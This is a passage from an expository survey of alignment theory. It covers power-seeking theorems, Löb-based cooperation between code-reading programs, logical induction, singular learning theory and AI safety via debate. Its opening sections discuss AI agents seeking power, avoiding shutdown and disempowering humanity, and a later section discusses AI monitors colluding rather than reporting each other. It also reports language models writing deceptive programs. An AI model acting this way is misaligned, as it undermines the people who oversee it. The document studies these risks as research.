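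This is consistent with the Pac-Man result, where the whole advantage of going right comes from being able to choose later. Going right is better two times in three if Pac-Man can then choose between the cherry and the apple, but only half the time if a coin toss decides. Gallow accepts a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, and also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the last of these, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to it.

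Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive might leave more to chance than ending its life. Pursuing something may not be rational even if it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational if it stopped to gather resources first.

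Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney measures an agent's position by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about from it. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it, assuming that the agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the position with the larger set, and may give something up or take some risk to get it.

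Tarsney applies this to survival with what he calls a modicum of idealisation. A living agent could do nothing, which would have the same results as being dead, so survival only adds options. Gallow would resist that step, since he argues that real-world outcomes include what the agent did, and the agent may care whether it is dead or alive but idle. If so, neither set of lotteries contains the other. Much of their disagreement about survival depends on how finely we describe outcomes.

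Tarsney also proves a limit on his own approach. No ranking of all positions by power can predict what agents with randomly generated goals will choose, unless we know more about how their goals arise. For example, suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving each of the others at ⅙.

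| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome, so neither position is simply more powerful.

This limit matters less when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most maximisers would have reason to seek such power, unless they can already expect very good results without it or seeking it has very large downsides. If AI agents instead coexist with many others of similar strength, and seeking power is risky and closes off other options, instrumental convergence may predict little. The theorem is therefore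 most informative about the situation that worries safety researchers most, but it doesn't show whether that situation will arise.

### From options to taking over

Even an agent that seeks power won't necessarily harm anyone. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjectured that optimal agents who care about the distant future would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", and acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

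Thorstad regards this gap as decisive. An argument for catastrophe must show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales also has reason to seek it. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown explains why people might fail to stop a hostile agent, but not why the agent would be hostile.

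Tarsney agrees that power in this sense is not always competitive. If several friends order a pizza together and each will accept any suggestion, each of them can get any toppings they choose. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one agent has the power to get an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a point closer to Thorstad's when they note that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

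Part of the disagreement is about how much evidence a warning needs. Thorstad wants an argument strong enough to justify the attention governments now give the danger. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". He stresses that he has not argued that real agents will have anything like random goals, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of them. The theorems describe agents that nobody will build if this training is easy. But if designers cannot easily check, before a system is in use, whether the training has worked, a tendency shared by most possible goals is a reason for caution even if they usually succeed.

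Tests of whether a trained model gathers resources or resists shutdown check the argument's conclusion, not the theorem. A model that always allowed people to switch it off would not refute the theorem, since some reward functions favour shutdown. A model that resisted would be direct evidence of a danger, but it might be imitating stories in its training data or avoiding an interruption to its task, and neither explanation depends on counting reward functions. Researchers could test the transfer assumption by training many agents in one environment, shuffling the rewards between runs, and counting how many agents keep their options open. In the Pac-Man example, optimal agents would do so in four runs out of six.

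## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code: from unlimited to limited proof search

Researchers can sometimes replace a transfer assumption with a theorem. They did this for a result about cooperation between programs that read each other's code, proving it first for unbounded agents and later for programs with a limited proof search.

The programs play the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In a standard version, a player's payoffs are:

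| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gains a player 1 whatever the opponent does. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, although both could have had 2.

The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The best reply to this program is a copy of it, because it defects against any other program, which then gets at most 1. But adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a later design that avoids this by occasionally acting without simulating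 its opponent.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program called *FairBot*. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

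It is not obvious what two FairBots do, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gives the answer. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so we can encode them as numbers, and arithmetic can then express statements about proofs. Write □φ for the statement "Peano arithmetic proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

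In words, if the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then they also prove φ. They therefore prove that implication only for statements φ that they already prove, though one might have expected them to prove it for every φ, including false ones.

Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □A → B. Similarly, □B → A.
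2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Together these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. These steps use only the programs' code and elementary facts about proofs, so Peano arithmetic can prove the result of step 3. By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B".

Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate. They can do so even if their authors wrote them in different programming languages.

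The proof of Löb's theorem takes only a few lines and shows how this avoids an endless chain of "A proves that B proves that A proves". It uses a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Arithmetic can then prove both that Ψ is provable and that this implies φ, so φ is provable. Since we assumed □φ → φ, φ is true. So if Ψ is provable, then φ, which is equivalent to Ψ. We have therefore proved Ψ, so Ψ is provable, and φ follows.

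FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof it uses a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot would defect against such a program, because FairBot defects only when no proof of cooperation exists, and an inconsistent system would prove everything.

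These programs are idealised in that they search for proofs without limit. On a real computer, FairBot would run for ever against a program that always defects, because checking longer and longer proofs never establishes that no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues called their move from programs to pure logic a "bait-and-switch". They argued, without proving it, that "with the right parameters" every theorem would also hold for programs that stop, because logicians had bounded versions of all the tools.

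### Limiting the search

Let FairBot(k) be a program that searches only for proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. One worry is that when two such programs play each other, each one's choice depends on the other's, so both searches reach the limit without finding a proof and both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected the search to fail in this way.

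They were wrong if k is large enough, as Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2019. Write □[n]φ for "φ has a proof of at most n symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a search limit that grows with k. Critch's theorem is that if a suitable proof system proves

□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k) for every k,

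then there is some threshold above which it proves p(k) for every k. For two FairBots, f(k) is just k, and p(k) is "two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate". The condition holds because finding a proof of cooperation makes them cooperate.

The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than the length of the self-referential argument. The general argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k mainly means writing that number down. In binary, a million takes 20 digits and a trillion takes 40. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument needs 1,000 symbols for each binary digit of k. With a limit of 10,000, which has 14 digits, the proof needs 14,000 symbols and does not fit. With a limit of 20,000, which has 15 digits, it needs 15,000 and fits. It also fits for every larger limit.

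The argument also requires the system to prove that a proof of a certain length exists, and this second proof may be longer than the first. Critch assumed that its length could be kept roughly proportional to that of the first. In that case, f(k) only has to outgrow the number of digits in k.

Critch also showed that the two programs can differ in code and search limit and still cooperate. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and must search further when its opponent's code is longer. On Critch's assumptions, adding 7ℓ² symbols to the basic search limit for an opponent of length ℓ is enough, if both programs' basic limits are large.

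### How large is large enough

Critch proved that a threshold exists but did not calculate it, and gave only a short argument that the increase in proof length would be proportional. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) chose a particular proof system and checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. They proved a weaker bound, in which the length may increase to roughly its sixteenth power. This step took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

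The weaker bound is sufficient because k eventually exceeds any fixed power of its number of digits. If the proof needed the full sixteenth power of the number of binary digits in k, k would have to be about 4 × 10³² before the proof fitted. The real threshold may be far lower, since the sixteenth power is only an upper bound. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, so for now the theorem holds for large enough k but gives no usable estimate of how large.

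Even a low threshold would not make the search practical for a program that tried every string of symbols in turn. An alphabet of ten symbols gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works when the designers know roughly what kind of opponent to expect, but the details of the proof vary with the programs. Critch and colleagues conjectured that, with a cleverer search, an ordinary computer could run two such programs. Duclaux and colleagues call the full search impractical and, without running the programs, prove what they would do.

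### Programs that defect unexpectedly

Critch and colleagues also studied the reverse of FairBot(k), which they call CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Two CUPODs with a large search limit both defect, even though CUPOD cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. The same theorem therefore guarantees whichever action requires a proof, cooperation or defection.

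Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot(k) meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, which suggests that they must act in opposite ways. Since nobody can exploit FairBot, it would have to be the one to defect. But Critch and colleagues saw that this was not a proof, because the swap does not apply inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem by designing a proof system in which swapping the two actions turns every proof into another proof of the same length. In that system the conjecture is true for every search limit.

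In another case the intuitive answer was wrong. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues set its behaviour as an exercise marked "easy", and answered that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program. In formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the "if" statement and make DIMCID defect. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues had used almost the same reasoning correctly for two copies of DIMCID, so knowing the theorem evidently did not make their intuition reliable in similar cases.

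The promise that everything would carry over to bounded programs is also unconfirmed for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded version that uses one proof system and one limit for both of its searches. Whether two copies cooperate depends on whether there is a short proof that another program's search fails. The system can always prove such a failure by checking every possible short proof, but nobody knows whether there is a proof about as long as the search limit. If there isn't one, the two PrudentBots defect. A bounded version with a stronger proof system for the second search, as in the original, might behave differently. The same open question affects 9 of the 78 pairings among twelve other programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed.

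### From proofs to real AI systems

The bounded theorem removes the assumption of unlimited search but keeps the others. Barasz and colleagues called the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial. A company may let others query its AI model without showing them its weights, and even someone who has the weights cannot read them like ordinary code. FairBot also defects against a cooperative opponent if the opponent's code is too tangled to prove anything about. A proof about the displayed code offers no protection if different code runs.

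Duclaux and colleagues relaxed the assumption of readable code in a simulation with eight simple programs, including FairBot(k). Each program received only a signal giving the probability that its opponent was each of the eight, and cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence and the signal reflected how opponents behave, mutual defection was the only stable outcome if the signal removed 47% or less of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required certainty, cooperation needed full transparency.

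The single sharp threshold depends on assuming that no short proofs of failed searches exist. If they do exist, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not through a single threshold. Real agents would also rarely know that their opponent was one of eight familiar programs. FairBot loses its protection here because it proves things about the programs it might be facing, and its actual opponent may not be one of those it counted as cooperative.

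The programs must also agree to some extent on what counts as a proof, though they don't need identical axioms. Barasz and colleagues showed that two unbounded FairBots can cooperate if their systems share a common core that is strong enough for the argument. One of them may even assume, falsely, that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. But that FairBot is easy to exploit. An opponent that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent will always defect, but the FairBot uses its false axiom to "prove" that the opponent cooperates, and so cooperates itself.

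Real AI systems mostly form beliefs by learning, not by proof. Critch and colleagues argue that the theorem needs only a few abilities that any general reasoner should have, such as deriving beliefs from other beliefs and representing the resources a derivation takes. They also extend it to programs that act at random. If each program cooperates with probability 0.9 once it has proved that the other cooperates with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 80% of the time when the limit on proof search is large. However, these programs prove exact statements about probabilities. A system that estimates what its opponent will do can be wrong, so it has no such guarantee against exploitation.

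Cooperation between AI systems may also be bad for people. Some safety methods have one AI system check another and report misbehaviour. If each system gains by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating means colluding against their overseers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest controlling how much AI systems can learn about one another.

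Language models can already play a version of the game by writing programs to play for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict what such programs will do, and studied the strategies that emerged when models played in pairs and in evolving populations. Some models' programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive, so readable code was not enough to ensure honest play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner consider such games a workable setting for studying cooperation and steering models towards it. But players can read only the submitted programs, not the models that wrote them. A proof about a program would not cover the model, which could submit a different program in the next game.

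## Logical induction and singular learning theory: guarantees that hold in the limit

Critch's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate if they search far enough for proofs, but nobody has worked out how far that is. Theorems about limits leave a similar gap. If a quantity tends to 0 as n grows, its size eventually falls below any positive number and stays there, but the limit does not determine when. For example, 1,000,000/n tends to 0, but at n = 1,000 it is 1,000. Replacing the first billion terms of a sequence with arbitrary numbers would not change its limit. A conclusion about a particular stage therefore also needs a bound on how far the quantity can be from its limit at that stage.

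Two theories in alignment research depend on theorems that hold in the limit. Logical induction describes how to reason well about mathematics with limited computing time, but its algorithm is far too slow to use. Singular learning theory describes learning from data, and researchers already apply measurements derived from it to language models.

### Prices for mathematical claims

Someone who has no time to compute the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably assign a 10% probability to its being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it is, so anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit. In effect, the theory requires a reasoner to know every consequence of its beliefs already.

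*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker requirement. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Prices change daily, and traders buy and sell at the current prices while a slow process publishes proved theorems. A trader's holdings have a value under each combination of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

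Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears on day 10. The trader has risked at most $5 by then and gains another 50 cents every day after that, so this market fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. A trader who buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each pays $5 in total. If a proof appears that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if neither statement is ever proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that logical induction is therefore more than a market in what will be proved.

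Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Each day it combines a growing list of efficient traders, each with a budget, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most $1/2ⁿ on day n, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gains never exceed ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none can. The proof requires traders to respond smoothly to prices. If they could switch abruptly, no price would work for a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents", which traders would buy just below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents.

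The criterion implies that every price converges. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could repeatedly buy one share low and sell it high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability.

Another consequence, *provability induction*, concerns statements that are easy to write down but hard to prove. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. We can prove it for any single input n by running the program, but this may take centuries. The theorem guarantees that the day-n price of the statement about input n approaches $1 as n grows, however much later it is proved. If the price were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share for less than 90 cents, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents.

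Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many correct formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one. Physicists who trusted the delta function because of its record were in a similar position. But the theorem applies only if every statement in the sequence is provable, which neither Hardy nor the physicists could know, and it doesn't give the number of successes needed.

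### Why there is no general deadline

"Logical Induction" acknowledges that its results come with "poor convergence bounds", and proves that a better algorithm could not fully solve this problem. Suppose a computer program could take any provable statement and name a day after which its price would always be above 99 cents, or above any other chosen level below $1. We could then find out whether any given statement has a proof by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price below one of these levels after the corresponding day. One of the searches must succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1. But no program can determine whether every statement has a proof, so no program can name these days for every provable statement. Useful bounds may still be possible for special kinds of statement.

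The criterion also doesn't restrict prices over any fixed period. A market that set prices at random for a million days and then copied a market that meets the criterion would still meet it. One of MIRI's 2016 reviewers had objected to an earlier property for a similar reason.

Alignment researchers have mainly used logical induction to show that certain kinds of reasoning are possible. An AI that improves its own reasoning needs grounds for trusting its later conclusions, but by Löb's theorem a consistent system of proof cannot establish in general that whatever it proves is true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists trust in one's own reasoning among the consequences of the logical induction criterion. Roughly, if the market learned today that a price would later be above 90 cents, it would set today's price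 at about 90 cents or more. This supports the view, which Soares had accepted in 2016, that reasoning with probabilities can avoid some obstacles to reasoning by proof. But this self-trust, too, is guaranteed only in the limit, so it cannot certify any particular change that an AI makes to itself. Garrabrant and colleagues also call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", and it has no way of deciding which questions are worth thinking about.

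### Trading accuracy against volume

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, concerns Bayesian learning. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts the data. A Bayesian learner does not choose one setting of the parameters. It spreads probability over all of them and shifts it towards those that predict well. After n data points, the probability of a region of settings is proportional to e^(−F), where

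F ≈ nL + λ log n.

F is the *free energy*, and the region with the lowest F has the highest probability. L is the lowest average loss per data point in the region, so nL is the total loss over the data. The number λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the allowed loss gets closer to L. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of L, then V(ε) is roughly cε^λ for small ε and some constant c.

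Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, give two examples with two parameters. The loss w₁² + w₂² forms a bowl, with V(ε) proportional to ε and λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along two crossing lines, with V(ε) proportional to ε^¼ and λ = ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the area V(ε) 10,000-fold in the first example but only tenfold in the second.

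The formula for F follows from this volume. With n data points, a learner can barely detect differences in loss smaller than 1/n. The region's weight is therefore about e^(−nL) · V(1/n), or c · e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), and taking minus the logarithm gives

nL + λ log n − log c.

The approximation leaves out log c because it does not grow with n. In some cases it also leaves out a term in log log n. In *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, Lin describes the integral behind this step as the theory's main link with algebraic geometry.

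In older statistics, the same formula has λ = d/2, where d is the number of parameters. This is correct when the loss curves upwards in every direction, as in the bowl. But in a neural network many different parameter settings compute the same function, so λ can be much smaller than d/2. Jesse Hoogland's introduction for alignment readers, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, gives this as the reason the older formula fails for such models.

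Suppose one solution costs 0.001 more loss per data point than another but has a λ that is lower by 100:

| Data points | Extra total loss | Saving from lower λ | Solution with lower F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,382 | the simpler one |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,612 | the more accurate one |

The switch comes at about 1.4 million data points, so the formula predicts that a learner can change abruptly from a crude solution to a more complex one as data accumulate.

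With finite data, the approximation can favour the wrong solution because it leaves out log c. In the example, the simpler solution's F is lower by 382 at a million data points. If its region were half as wide in 600 directions, λ would stay the same but c would shrink by a factor of 2⁶⁰⁰. This would add 416 to its F, so the more accurate solution would have the lower F, but the approximation would still favour the simpler one.

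### From Bayesian learning to trained networks

Safety researchers are interested in the theory because two networks can do equally well on their training data and behave differently elsewhere. One might have learned a general rule and the other a shortcut, and researchers could not tell which was which from the loss. *Patterning* (2026) explains that, among solutions with equal loss, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lowest λ. Researchers also hope to use changes in λ during training to detect when a network acquires a new ability, even if they don't know in advance what to look for.

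One objection is that networks are not trained by Bayesian sampling. Ordinary training starts from one random setting of the parameters and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss, so it may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. A commenter on Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* notes that networks trained on modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution exists. The commenter thinks this can't be explained without distinguishing training from Bayesian sampling.

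Skalse's own objection is that a low λ need not mean simplicity in any ordinary sense. Skalse describes a learning machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials. One can choose how the parameters determine the polynomial so that a complicated polynomial has a lower λ than a simple one, for instance by letting many more parameter settings produce it. The theory applies to this machine, and Bayesian learning would favour the complicated polynomial.

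A defender of the theory accepted the example but replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a given model, not how complicated the resulting function is. The defender also granted that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, and that some introductions had led readers to think it did. Both sides eventually agreed that λ probably correlates with simplicity in neural networks, but that the mathematics does not prove this. The defender now thought the theory's value lay in understanding sudden changes during training.

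### How much data the limit needs

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorem but argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that real networks may never have enough data for the theorem's limit to matter. The example is a network with 128 hidden units and 256 parameters that must output 0 for every input. Vaintrob writes the network's output as a sum of standard curves, or modes, whose contributions to the loss shrink quickly from one mode to the next. A learner with n data points cannot detect contributions much smaller than 1/n, so only the first few modes constrain the parameters, and each adds at most about ½ to the measured λ.

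Suppose, to use simpler numbers than Vaintrob's, that each mode contributes a tenth as much as the one before. A trillion (10¹²) data points then reveal about 12 modes, so the measured λ is at most about 6. Vaintrob gave the limiting value as 64. Reaching it would require 128 modes and 10¹²⁸ data points. In Vaintrob's simulation the measured value kept growing, roughly as the square of log n, though Vaintrob warns that such measurements are unreliable.

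A reader and Watanabe pointed out that 64 is wrong and that the true value is much lower. In the comments on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob agreed but maintained that the basic problem remains. But with the simplified numbers, a limiting value of 6 would need 10¹² data points instead of 10¹²⁸, so the original calculation does not show that this network needs an astronomical amount of data. Larger networks might, depending on how fast λ grows with their size. For a linear network learning the same task, λ does not grow with the width.

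Vaintrob accepts that the measurements correctly show how much room the parameters have at a given level of accuracy, which is useful for understanding a network. The mistake, in Vaintrob's view, is to assume that the result is the λ of Watanabe's theorem, when it may depend mostly on the widths that the limit ignores.

### Testing the measurements

To estimate λ, researchers start from the trained parameters and let them wander at random, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point. They then calculate

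λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start).

With a million data points and an average rise of 0.001, the estimate is about 72. Watanabe proved in 2013 that such estimates are correct on average as the number of data points grows without limit, provided that the wandering visits settings with exactly the right frequencies. For large networks, researchers compute each step from a small sample of the data, and Furman and Lau note that the guarantee then no longer applies.

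The best tests use deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. A single matrix could do the same job, but using several gives the loss a complicated shape. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for λ in these networks in 2024, and Furman and Lau found that the estimates matched it in networks of up to 100 million parameters. However, the formula gives the lowest λ among all the best parameter settings, and Furman and Lau measured at randomly chosen ones, where the true value might be higher.

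Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by generating settings whose λ they could calculate exactly. They compared five sampling methods. Each gave accurate averages at some step size, but many runs of SGLD, the most common method, broke down at the step sizes where its average was accurate. A version that adapts its steps to each parameter was more reliable. SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the solutions where λ was lowest, while the adaptive methods overestimated it at more typical solutions. Tests on typical solutions covered only networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating the true λ for larger networks soon takes too much computation.

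Hitchcock and Hoogland also showed that the usual proofs that such sampling works do not apply to deep linear networks, because the loss grows too steeply far from its minimum. Their experiments also fall outside the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, because the parameter space is unbounded. They call the success of the estimates an open theoretical problem. The replica method in physics also worked before anyone had proved that it should.

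Few true values of λ are available for comparison in ordinary, nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ for some shallow networks, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes λ exactly, but only for models with two parameters.

### Language models

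Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to language models with billions of parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that this requires choosing n, how strongly to favour low loss, and how strongly to pull the parameters back to their starting point.

*Susceptibilities* are a related measurement of how parts of a network respond to small changes in the mix of data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used them to sort patterns of text in Pythia-14M, a small open language model, and found 510 interpretable groups. Of these, 50.8% matched features that a different method, the sparse autoencoder, had found. The groups remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

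A stricter test compares the measurements with a mechanism identified independently. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B matches closing brackets to opening ones. They found which parts of the model were responsible by altering the parts' outputs and seeing how the predictions changed. They then measured the loss around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training.

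The standard method of estimating λ did badly because it moved each parameter by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained network. Pulling the parameters towards their trained values strongly enough to prevent this made the result depend only on the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore sampled only parameter settings that preserved the predictions. Changes in the curvature of the loss then correlated with changes in a component's importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, and curvature is a standard measurement that does not require singular learning theory. A count of the tightly constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to individual components, but it did not track the growth of a bracket-matching component after it had formed.

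The results for linear networks are some evidence for the transfer assumption as well as for the tool, because the estimates matched the limiting λ with a finite amount of data. Vaintrob accepts that λ can be meaningful for such networks. The results for language models mainly support the tool. They fit both the view that Watanabe's limit describes these models and Vaintrob's view that the measurements reflect how much room the parameters have at one level of accuracy. Researchers could help to decide between these explanations by measuring the same trained network at increasing values of n, without retraining it. If the limit is relevant, the estimates should level off. To test the formula for F, researchers would also have to train networks on different amounts of data and check whether the preferred solution changes at the predicted amount.

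## AI safety via debate: a complexity theorem and imperfect judges

The theorem behind *debate*, a method for supervising AI systems, idealises the participants, whereas theorems about limits idealise the amount of time or data. Developers often train AI systems by having people rate the systems' answers, but this fails when an answer is too complicated for a person to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting two AI systems argue in front of the person instead.

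The two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports, because each debater gains by mentioning whatever weakens the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

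### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems need. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge can check a short proof that a single AI system supplies with its answer, but it can settle any question in *PSPACE* if two systems debate perfectly. This class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes.

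The proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE question can be turned into a game of manageable length in which the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. A fast algorithm can tell who has won a finished game, just as an amateur who cannot evaluate a Go champion's moves can still count the score at the end. A single game between two perfect players therefore reveals the answer.

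One of the paper's examples is counting primes. There are six primes from 1 to 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. She must divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and because her two numbers add up to seven, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides that half again, and so on:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
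|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up and then checks one fact, whether 15 is prime. Bob wins because 15 is 3 × 5. No matter how Alice had divided her total, she would have ended up defending a false claim about a single number. The tree of possible debates has 16 endings, and the judge sees only one of them. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about the primes up to a trillion takes about 40 rounds.

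Irving and colleagues described these arguments as "analogies only", because they idealise debates with real people and AI systems in at least three ways.

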